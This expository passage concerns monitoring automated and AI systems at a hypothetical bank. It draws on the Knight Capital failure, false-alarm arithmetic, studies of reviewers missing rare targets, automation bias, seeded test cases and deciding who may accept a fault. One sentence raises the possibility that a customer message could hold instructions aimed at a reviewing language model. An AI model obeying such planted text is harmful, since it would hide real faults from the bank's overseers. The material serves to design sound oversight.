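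Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

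At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg. The function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending new ones. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

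Senior staff saw the unwanted positions as soon as the market opened. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raise alerts or stop orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

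More frequent checks would have made little difference to this delay. The emails went out in real time and provided evidence 89 minutes before the market opened, but nobody started triage. After the opening, staff noticed the positions at once but lost time deciding what to do and fixing the problem. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation, or a procedure for handling the emails, could have prevented the losses. It also criticised the lack of a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have stopped the router even if nobody knew why it was failing.

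The emails look more obvious in hindsight than they did that morning. The SEC does not say how many similar messages staff received on an ordinary day, so it is hard to judge how easily someone could have picked these out.

A bank that moves to hourly checks can create a similar problem. Suppose its analyst can investigate eight alerts a day and the new checks raise ten. After 20 working days, 40 alerts are waiting. If the analyst takes them in order, a real fault then waits five working days for triage, longer than the 3.5 days the faster checks saved. Office hours also cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an alert on Friday night may save no time unless someone is on call.

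### The case for scheduled review

A scheduled review has more data, which matters most for small groups. If 5,000 of the bank's million daily messages are theft reports, the daily sample of 1,000 contains about five. If the model's error rate on these reports rises from 10% to 15%, the expected number of mistakes in the daily sample goes from 0.5 to 0.75, too small a change to detect in a day. Over a quarter, the sample contains about 450 theft reports, and the expected number of mistakes rises from 45 to 67.5, which is about 3.5 standard deviations above normal.

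Slow trends are also easier to see in a review. If the overall error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, the daily change is too small to distinguish from random variation. Thirteen weekly averages, each based on 7,000 messages, would show a fairly steady rise from about 2.0% to 2.9%.

Scheduled reviews also cost less than real-time monitoring, particularly when a person has to judge the outputs. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that the cost of comprehensive monitoring was a barrier, and that requiring a human in the loop added to it. A review also gives people time to think. Knight's engineers removed the correct code during an emergency, and might not have done so if they'd had an hour to study the eight servers.

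But a review can miss a short, severe fault. Suppose the bank's model sends half of all messages to the wrong queue for two hours, which adds about 40,000 mistakes. The day's sample would contain about 60 mistakes instead of 20 and would set off the alert. In a sample covering the whole quarter, the fault would add only 40 mistakes to the usual 1,800, a difference small enough to occur by chance.

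Staff can also carry out scheduled reviews routinely without learning from them. Knight had written procedures for regularly reviewing its controls, but staff disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate a control or only confirm that it existed. According to the SEC, reviewers never considered whether the router might malfunction or what might happen to old code left on its servers. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a system used test data in live trading. It corrected that system but did not examine whether its controls could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

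Yet a review was the best chance to find Power Peg before 2012. The function had been broken for seven years but produced no trades in that time, so monitoring the router's output would not have revealed it. Someone reviewing a list of the code on each server could have asked why the function was still there.

### The cost of a shorter interval

A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect the interval between checks. Let c be the cost of one check, f the average number of new faults a day, and h the harm a fault does each day. If the bank checks every T days, it pays c ÷ T a day for the checks. Faults wait T ÷ 2 days on average for the next check, which costs f × h × T ÷ 2 a day. The total is lowest when:

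T = √(2c ÷ (f × h))

Suppose a fault begins once every 100 days on average and does 5,000 euros of harm a day, so f × h is 50. If a check costs 100 euros of staff time, the best interval between checks is two days. An automatic check that costs one cent should run about every half hour.

False alarms lengthen the best interval between automatic checks. If each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and an analyst spends 100 euros' worth of time on each alarm, the average cost of a check rises from 0.01 to 1.01 euros and the best interval from half an hour to almost five hours. Reducing false alarms would therefore let the bank check more often, while a cheaper computer would make almost no difference.

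The formula omits the 30-day wait for closed cases because the wait adds the same harm whatever the interval. The formula also assumes that harm grows steadily and that a check always finds a fault that has become visible. The bank will know f and h only roughly, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in those estimates. For example, if the bank's estimate of f × h is four times too high, the interval will be half the ideal length.

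### Sorting signals by response

The bank can run some checks on each message and leave others for a scheduled review, which Naveed and colleagues call hybrid monitoring. For each signal, the bank mainly has to decide whether a program should act at once, someone should be called, or the matter can wait.

| Response | Suitable signals | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Block at once | A single record is good evidence, harm is fast, and a wrong block is cheap to undo | An agent tries to block a card that the customer did not report |
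| Page someone | Harm is growing, but the right response depends on the cause | Blank messages exceed 1% of the total for ten minutes |
| Review weekly | The evidence needs a larger sample, and a few days' delay does limited harm | The error rate of each queue |
| Review quarterly | The question concerns the checks themselves or a slow change | Whether the reference window, limits and list of checks still fit the system |

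The choice to block can be put as a calculation. Let p be the probability that a flagged action is wrong, H the harm if it goes ahead, and C the cost of blocking a correct action. Blocking is better on average when:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If a missed theft costs 1,000 euros and an unnecessary block on a card costs 20, the program should block the card whenever the probability of theft is above about 2%. Sending a mortgage question to the wrong queue might cost 5 euros, and holding back a correctly sorted message might cost 20. The program should then hold the message only if the probability that it was sorted wrongly is above 80%, and a weekly review is probably enough.

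Blocking also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. A faulty guardrail repeats its mistake as fast as the system processes messages. If a rule wrongly stops 0.1% of a million messages a day, it affects 1,000 customers daily. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing automatic responses in stages. The software first suggests an action, then carries it out with a person's approval, and acts alone only after its choices have proved correct.

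Some checks should follow events instead of a fixed schedule. The bank began misplacing theft reports on the Monday it put Sorter 15 into service, and Knight and Anthropic both introduced faults when they deployed new software or settings. A bank could read 5,000 messages on the day of a new release and later return to 1,000 a day. It would then read more when a fault was more likely, without having to read the larger sample all year.

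Teams can also combine the categories. A real-time check on blank text might page an engineer, who restores the old version of the app. At the next weekly review, staff count the customers who never received an answer. At the quarterly review, they ask why nobody tested the app with the model before release. Knight's response to its loss in 2011 did not include that last step.

### What organisations do, and how well it works

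Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, which describe scheduled, real-time and hybrid monitoring for every type of model. For traditional models, such as regression and decision trees, the sources focus more on scheduled and real-time monitoring. For deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, they are spread more evenly across the three approaches. For generative AI, they report more real-time monitoring, which is used to capture conversations as they happen and to enforce guardrails.

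This pattern matches how long the evidence takes to arrive. The accuracy of a traditional credit model's score depends on later outcomes, so much of the evidence comes in batches. A chatbot can insult a customer in its first reply, and a guardrail can stop that reply only before it is sent. Naveed and colleagues consider that the right monitoring frequency depends on how late the evidence arrives, how severe a failure would be, what monitoring costs and how much judgement it requires. They do not treat real-time monitoring as more advanced than scheduled review.

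The sources describe what people build or sell, but contain much less evidence about whether it works. Of the 78 approaches and tools, 45 have no formal evaluation, and most of those are vendors' claims. Another 24 were tested offline or in controlled settings, and nine were evaluated in live production. Sentry, a monitoring company, reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and cites 20–30% faster resolution of incidents, but the review lists this among the claims without a formal evaluation.

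Evidence is weakest for generative AI, where real-time monitoring is most prominent. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 were published outside the academic literature and 33 are websites for tools. Existing evaluations also concentrate on technical measures, such as how accurately a monitor detects problems and how quickly it runs. An organisation comparing hourly checks with weekly ones would also need to know how long people took to respond and how much harm they prevented. Naveed and colleagues recommend that future studies measure detection delay, the success of the response and the human effort involved.

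The review finds that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often gives people more to investigate without improving the response. Nineteen of its sources report difficulty choosing between competing aims, such as catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms, but only nine offer help with that choice.

Specialists at NIST's workshops had not agreed on a frequency either. Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to monitor and whether a schedule or particular events should determine this. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted to know how often to repeat a full evaluation of a system, and the literature also raises the questions of what should trigger one and when an organisation may stop. A single answer is unlikely, because a loan default becomes visible two years later than a blank message.

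### What Article 72 of the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale or first use, which it calls post-market monitoring. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the purpose as learning from a system's use and identifying any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The law firm CMS lists as main requirements that the monitoring cover the system's whole lifetime, allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act and, where relevant, include its interaction with other AI systems.

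Providers must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The original law required the Commission to adopt a binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of its contents. After this year's amendments, the Commission will instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, according to *Article 72*, an explanatory page on RGPD.com. That is three months before the high-risk rules begin to apply to loan models.

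Article 72 sets no interval between checks, so the bank's plan for its loan model could combine a real-time check for missing income figures with a quarterly comparison of predictions and defaults. The bank would need to explain in the plan how the quarterly comparison accounts for loans too recent to have defaulted, and who acts on a poor result. It may build the plan into the monitoring it already does under financial services law, provided this gives equivalent protection.

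## How well people judge alerts

The person assigned in the bank's monitoring plan to act on poor results must first pick them out from many harmless ones. Companies and regulators often call this person a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for three jobs: approving each action, triaging alerts, and supervising a system they have the power to stop.

### Approval, triage and supervision

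When an agent needs approval, it does not act until a person agrees. The bank's agent for theft reports might need a clerk to confirm every card before blocking it. If the agent proposes 5,000 blocks a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them takes 83 hours a day, which is the work of about ten clerks. The clerks can stop any wrong block, but they never see a theft report that the agent did not act on. A clerk who has approved hundreds of blocks may also stop comparing the card numbers.

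In triage, a person judges only the cases that a detector has flagged. This takes far less work than reading everything, but the person never sees a fault that raises no alert.

Under supervision, the system acts alone while a person watches the totals and can switch it off. One supervisor can cover a million predictions a day, but harm begins before she notices it. She needs clear authority to act and a clear rule about when to do so. Knight Capital's staff had no clear rule about when to act.

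Strictly speaking, a human is in the loop only for approval and triage, because a supervised system does not wait for anyone's judgement. A bank that buys software with "a human in the loop" should ask whether the seller means approval, triage or supervision.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 100 of the bank's million daily predictions are faults that matter, such as misplaced theft reports. A detector raises an alert for 99% of them and a false alarm for 1% of the other predictions. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

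P(fault | alert) = P(fault) × P(alert | fault) ÷ [P(fault) × P(alert | fault) + P(no fault) × P(alert | no fault)]

= 0.0001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0098

The detector finds 99 faults and raises 9,999 false alarms a day, so fewer than one in 100 of its 10,098 alerts is real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 842 hours, the daily work of more than 100 people.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this calculation to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is.

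Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector caught every attack, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If it dropped from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall from 66% to 58%.

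He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer can tolerate. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to break in while a building is in normal use, because the guards are then more used to false alarms.

The table compares several changes the bank could make, assuming that similar alerts come in groups of ten, that staff can judge a group in five minutes, and that ranking alerts by likely harm puts 80 of the 99 real alerts in the top 500.

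| Change | Items to read | Real faults included | Share of items that are real | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,098 | 99 | 1.0% | 842 |
| The detector catches every fault | 10,099 | 100 | 1.0% | 842 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 1,099 | 99 | 9.0% | 92 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and detection to 80% | 1,080 | 80 | 7.4% | 90 |
| Staff read groups of ten alerts | 1,010 groups | 99, in about 10 groups | 1.0% | 84 |
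| Staff read only the top 500 alerts | 500 | 80 | 16% | 42 |

Reducing false alarms helps most, because it saves nine-tenths of the work without missing any faults. If the bank has to raise the alert limit to do this, it may miss some faults, as in the fourth row. Ranking saves even more time but leaves 19 real alerts unread. The bank could put those at the top of the next day's list, but a theft might be complete by then.

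Grouping saves time but doesn't make the average item more likely to be real. In Axelsson's example, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, combining the log records into 100,000 events of ten records each reduces false alarms from ten a day to one, but attacks make up the same share of events as of records. Grouping can be more informative if real faults cluster and false alarms do not. For example, sixty theft reports in the wrong queue after a new release are much stronger evidence of a fault than one. But an analyst who wrongly dismisses a group dismisses every case in it.

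The bank could also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose the bank could test each prediction twice with independent evidence and required two alerts before anyone investigated. It would find 98 faults and raise 100 false alarms, so about half the cases investigated would be real faults. The two tests would have to make unrelated mistakes, because a second alert triggered by the same odd phrase as the first would add no evidence.

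### Missing what is rare

Experiments on visual search give good reason to doubt the table's assumption that analysts recognise every real alert they open. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping, half-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the rare condition, twelve people each judged 2,000 displays, about 20 of which contained a tool. They also decided that a display had no tool much faster than when tools were common, which suggests that they gave up sooner.

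The bank's 99 real alerts are also about 1% of the total. If analysts missed 30% of them, they would find 69. The whole process would then catch 69% of faults, even though the detector catches 99%.

Rarer targets can be even harder to find. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. The study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency reduced detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The 92% also shows that people don't always miss 30% of targets that appear around 1% of the time, so the bank can't take its own miss rate from a different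 task.

Professionals also miss rare targets, though they may try harder than students and game players. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that people trained to search luggage missed more targets when targets were rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the breast screening of a large hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. Fourteen radiologists read the added cases, one radiologist per case, and missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

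In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The radiologists could therefore see most of the signs when they expected to find them. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study, but Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference, since the readers had more reason to be careful when they believed the patients were real.

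Judging emails is closer to the bank's work than inspecting X-rays is. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 email interactions each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Each participant at that rate saw only three attacks, so the results are better evidence about groups than about any one person's skill. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a prevalence paradox, meaning that as automatic filters remove more attacks, people become worse at catching those that remain.

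The paradox affects the bank's clerk and analyst differently. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so the clerk who approves its actions may miss a larger share of them. A detector with fewer false alarms should make the analyst's triage easier, because a larger share of the alerts are real.

### Following bad advice

People may also miss a fault because a machine has told them that nothing is wrong. This can reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this bias in 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

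*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a study of how suggestions affected people reading mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, at 82.3% and 45.5%. The review adds that these figures may not apply to a real product, because the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice.

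A wrong all-clear is particularly dangerous in triage. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The bank's analysts could miss real incidents in the same way if alerts are labelled "probably harmless" before they open them.

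Other tasks show smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Based on the overall figures, advice would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time. But advice that helps on average can still do harm in the rare cases that matter most.

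Ten of the 57 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describe problems such as over-reliance, while others report that clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust in a system after seeing it make mistakes.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed marks that a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist, had made on mammograms from 220 women. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from another radiologist. They corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person, and 13.6% when they did not know. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

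Despite the closer scrutiny, final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), mainly because the AI flagged more healthy breasts. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the system. The sample also had a high proportion of cancers, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would behave when almost every case is healthy.

### Green's objection to required oversight

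In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence is against it. In his view, requiring human oversight can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and it lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who failed to catch the fault. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review.

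Imperfect oversight is better than none only if the bank would have used the same model anyway. Analysts who find 69 of 100 faults prevent harm the model would otherwise cause, but a bank that expects review may accept a worse model. Suppose it would reject a model with more than 50 serious faults a day if nobody reviewed the outputs, but accepts one with 200 because it expects reviewers to catch 90% and miss only 20. If reviewers catch 69%, 62 faults get through, more than the bank would have tolerated without any review.

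Another reply is that organisations can design oversight better. Sossavi and colleagues increased corrections by telling reviewers who the case's first reader was. This weakens any claim that people cannot do the job, but it supports Green's demand for evidence, since only measurement can show whether a design works. A person may also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. For example, a refused borrower can explain her circumstances to a loan officer, and someone with authority to close a case can answer for the decision, but neither benefit is evidence that the officer will notice a fault in the model.

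Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Naveed and colleagues write that monitoring depends on clear responsibilities and access to contextual information as well as accurate detection. For example, even a careful clerk can't tell whether the agent chose the right card number if she can't see both of the customer's card numbers.

### Seeded test cases

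A seeded test case is a known fault that the organisation inserts into a reviewer's ordinary work. Many countries require a version of this at airports, where software adds fictitious guns or explosives to X-ray images of travellers' bags. A screener who spots one immediately learns that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must get more training.

Seeded cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T among shapes like an L. In the first experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 seeded displays with a T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment, 32 people looked for a T or an O, and seeded displays raised the share of targets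 they found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The improvement depended on what people practised. When every test case contained the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. If the bank's test alerts all involve stolen bags, analysts may get better at recognising those but not at noticing that the agent blocked the wrong card. Becker and colleagues conclude that test cases work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

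*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms.

At the bank, adding 100 seeded cases a day would raise the share of alerts with a real or planted fault from 1% to about 2%, and reading them would take eight hours. A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted faults scores 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 200 cases and the same score, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. The bank would have to keep the seeded cases out of its real records and stop them from triggering letters or card blocks. Evans and colleagues used fictitious names, and radiologists were told that a case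 was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

### Second readers and rotation

If two analysts each miss 30% of real alerts, and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same alert only 9% of the time. The bank would then find 90 of the 99 instead of 69. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe found some support for the assumption that misses are unrelated. They showed people the same display of letters twice and found that, when the letters were clearly visible, missing a target the first time did not predict missing it the second time. People could therefore find many of the missed targets by looking again.

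Evidence on second readers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the misses caused by rarity and another in which it did not. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, first readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and second readers found it in 20 of them. If the two readers' errors had been independent, second readers with the first radiologists' 84% sensitivity would have found it in about 44. The errors were not independent because some cancers are hard for everyone to see and the second readers could see the first reader's marks. The bank should therefore have its second analyst record a judgement before seeing the first analyst's.

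Reading all 10,098 alerts twice would take 1,683 hours a day. If the bank reduced its false-alarm rate to 0.1%, two readings would take 183 hours a day, far less than a single reading takes now.

Moving analysts to other tasks every few hours may help with fatigue. It is less likely to prevent misses caused by the rarity of real alerts, because a rested analyst still expects only one alert in 100 to be real. Seeded cases can help show whether fatigue is causing misses. If an analyst finds 80% of them in the first hour and 60% in the fourth, shorter shifts are worth trying. If the rate is 70% all day, shorter shifts probably won't help.

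### Checking dismissed alerts

The bank can also measure misses by asking another analyst to read a random sample of dismissed alerts. Suppose the first analysts find 69 faults and dismiss the other 30 along with all 9,999 false alarms. About 0.3% of the dismissed alerts would be real faults. A sample of 500 would contain 1.5 real faults on average, and about one sample in five would contain none, so finding none is weak evidence that the first analysts missed nothing.

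Over 20 working days, the samples add up to 10,000 alerts and contain about 30 real faults. From that count, the bank could estimate that analysts miss between about 20 and 43 faults a day. The extra reading adds 5% to the work. But if the checker also misses 30% of the faults in her sample, she'll find only 21, and the estimate will be too low. The bank can detect this by including seeded cases in her sample. Neither method finds faults that raised no alert, so the bank still needs its random sample of all messages.

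### Language models as first reviewers

The bank could ask a language model to read every alert first and pass on only those that seem real. Suppose the model passes on 95% of real alerts and 10% of false ones. Analysts then receive 94 real alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, which take 91 hours to read instead of 842. The model discards five real alerts, so if analysts still miss 30% of the real alerts they see, they find 66 faults instead of 69. But real alerts now make up nearly 9% of the total, and if that lowers the analysts' miss rate below about 26%, the bank finds more faults than before.

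When faults are rare, measuring how often such a model agrees with people can be a badly misleading way to decide whether it is good enough. In the example, 99% of alerts are false, so a program that dismisses every alert agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time, while the useful model agrees only 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the result by the largest possible improvement on chance. The program that dismisses everything scores zero. Sossavi and colleagues report 86.6% agreement between first and second readers and a kappa of 0.706, which implies about 54% agreement by chance. They also found that second readers agreed with the AI in 80.3% of cases and with other radiologists in 92.8%. Their AI marks images and is not a language model, but the result illustrates that agreement also doesn't show who was right.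 For its own model, the bank needs to measure the share of real faults passed on and the share of false alarms dismissed, using cases whose answers it has checked.

An average can also hide systematic errors. If the reviewing model, like the sorting model, classifies "Someone took my bag" as a request for a new card, it will dismiss the faults the bank wants to find. It might pass on 95% of all real alerts but none of the theft reports phrased this way. Running the same model again may repeat the mistake, whereas a person's second look at a clearly visible target depends less on the first. The bank can test for such errors by rewriting known theft reports in many ways, such as changing their length or sentence order, and checking whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't. It should also test messages that contain instructions to the reviewing model, since a thief could write one.

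People who read the model's explanation may accept it even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias, even when its advice was wrong. The bank could tell analysts that a language model has screened an alert but hide its verdict until they record their own. It would also have to send them a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed, unlabelled and mixed in with the rest, because otherwise nobody would see any of the five real faults the model discards each day.

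## Who decides that an incident is acceptable

A manager at the bank could learn that the screening model discards five real faults each day and decide to change nothing, because having people read every alert costs too much. This is risk acceptance, a decision by someone with authority to leave a known fault or risk uncorrected. The decision can be legitimate, since no organisation can repair everything, but it depends on two earlier judgements that people often treat as part of it.

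### Fact, severity and acceptance

Sorter 15 sent 60 theft reports to the replacement-cards queue, which anyone with access to the prediction log can confirm. The fault's severity depends on how many people it could hurt, how badly, and whether the bank can undo the damage. A fraud specialist can estimate that better than the engineer who trained the model. Deciding whether the bank may accept the fault takes authority as well as data, because it means weighing customers' losses against the bank's costs.

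Merging the judgements leads to mistakes. An analyst who expects her manager to tolerate a fault may record it as minor, and the next reader will take the entry as an estimate of harm. A team that is still confirming the facts may tell nobody, even when a theft is probable enough to report. Someone who says "It's within the 2%" about a particular customer has usually decided that her loss is acceptable, though the remark sounds like a measurement. The bank can reduce these mistakes by giving each judgement its own field in the incident record, with the name of the person who made it.

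### Three hard cases

An event is an incident that needs a response if it "caused or could cause harm." This test is easy to apply to stolen cards but harder elsewhere.

Suppose a drift detector raises an alert because more customers now open their messages with "Hi". The detector correctly identified a change in the data, but the alert is a false alarm because the change harms nobody. Almost any change could cause harm somehow, so a workable limit on "could cause harm" is that somebody can describe the steps from the change to an injured person. Anybody could describe those steps for the microphone button, which brought in dictated messages that the model sorts badly, but nobody can for the greeting.

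In another case, a customer who has left a violent partner asks the bank to keep her new address secret. The model sends her message to the general correspondence queue, and a clerk posts a confirmation, with the new address on it, to her old home. This is an incident, even though the bank made 20,000 sorting mistakes that day, as expected, and none of its measurements changed. The managers who approved a 2% error rate were thinking of ordinary mistakes, which cost about 5 euros each on average, or 100,000 euros a day. Their approval can't reasonably extend to a mistake that puts someone's life in danger.

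The loan model raises a different difficulty because it can do harm while working as designed. The bank's trial suggests that about 2,640 of the 3,000 refused applicants would have repaid. The bank accepted such refusals when it set its limit, and if each one counted as an incident, staff would have to reconsider the same policy thousands of times. The refusals should be treated as an incident if they cause harm that the people who approved the model didn't know about or had no right to accept. Both may be true if the refusals turn out to fall mainly on women returning from maternity leave.

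### Tolerance in advance and acceptance afterwards

A tolerance is a limit, such as 35 mistakes in the daily sample, that the bank sets before it knows which customers a fault will hurt. Risk acceptance comes later and concerns a particular fault. The people who set a tolerance are under less pressure, because no release date or reputation yet depends on the answer. But they also know less, and nobody who chose 35 was thinking of the customer with the secret address.

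Staff should therefore use a tolerance only to determine when they have to ask for a decision. The count of 21 mistakes didn't give the analyst authority to leave 60 stolen cards active. Equally, a manager may accept a count of 36 if the extra mistakes are harmless. Naveed and colleagues observe that thresholds, the priority of alerts and when to intervene depend on a system's goals and setting. They conclude that data scientists, engineers, domain experts, system owners and managers have to coordinate on them. Somebody must still make the final decision, and Rao and colleagues list responsibility for monitoring among the field's open questions.

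### Six possible deciders

The table compares the people who could decide whether the bank may live with the misplaced theft reports.

| Decider | Knowledge | Incentive | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner, the manager responsible for the model's performance | The model's weaknesses and past faults | Keep the model in use | Hours | To a department head |
| On-call engineer | The state of the system at that moment | Close the alert and restore service | Minutes | To a team leader |
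| Head of product | Benefits to customers and revenue | Meet targets and launch dates | Hours or days | To the chief executive |
| Independent risk or safety function | Faults across many models | Avoid a harmful approval | Days | To the board |
| Affected customers | The harm as they experience it | Avoid loss | They usually learn last | Only to themselves |
| Regulator | The law and similar cases elsewhere | Protect the public and avoid criticism | Weeks or months | To courts and parliament |

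The model owner can best judge whether a fault is new and how hard it would be to repair. But she is a poor judge of whether customers should have to tolerate it, because accepting the fault spares her team the repair work and embarrassment.

An on-call engineer is working when the fault happens and can decide right away, and an hour's delay matters when cards are stolen. But the engineer may not know what a thief can do with a card in two days, and a junior employee has little authority to accept a loss on the bank's behalf.

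Somebody has to weigh the harm against the benefits, and the head of product is well placed to do it. Switching off the sorting model would delay all one million messages, including the other theft reports. But she meets her targets by delivering the benefits, while most of the harm falls on customers and other departments' budgets.

Staff in an independent risk function neither build the model nor profit from it, but they rely on the model owner for much of their information. They are also biased toward caution, because a board will blame them if a fault they accepted becomes a scandal but rarely if they delay a useful system.

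Customers have the strongest moral claim to decide, since the money is theirs. But each customer can accept the risk only for her own card, and the bank would struggle to consult all 60 while the fraud is under way. Consumer groups could help set tolerances in advance.

A regulator can decide on behalf of the public and may have seen the same fault at other banks. But it learns mainly what banks report to it, and it would take weeks to make a decision that would be useless after two hours of card theft.

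The power to stop a model and the power to accept a fault need not belong to the same person. Returning to the earlier version unnecessarily might take the bank a few hours of work. If 30 theft reports a day go astray and each costs a customer 1,000 euros, wrongly accepting the fault costs 30,000 euros a day. The bank can therefore let the on-call engineer stop the new version without anyone's approval, but let only a senior person in the risk function accept the fault, after hearing from the model owner and the head of product. This works less well where stopping the model is dangerous, as with a hospital alarm, and the engineer then needs a fallback that others have approved beforehand.

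### Bank supervisors' guidance, old and new

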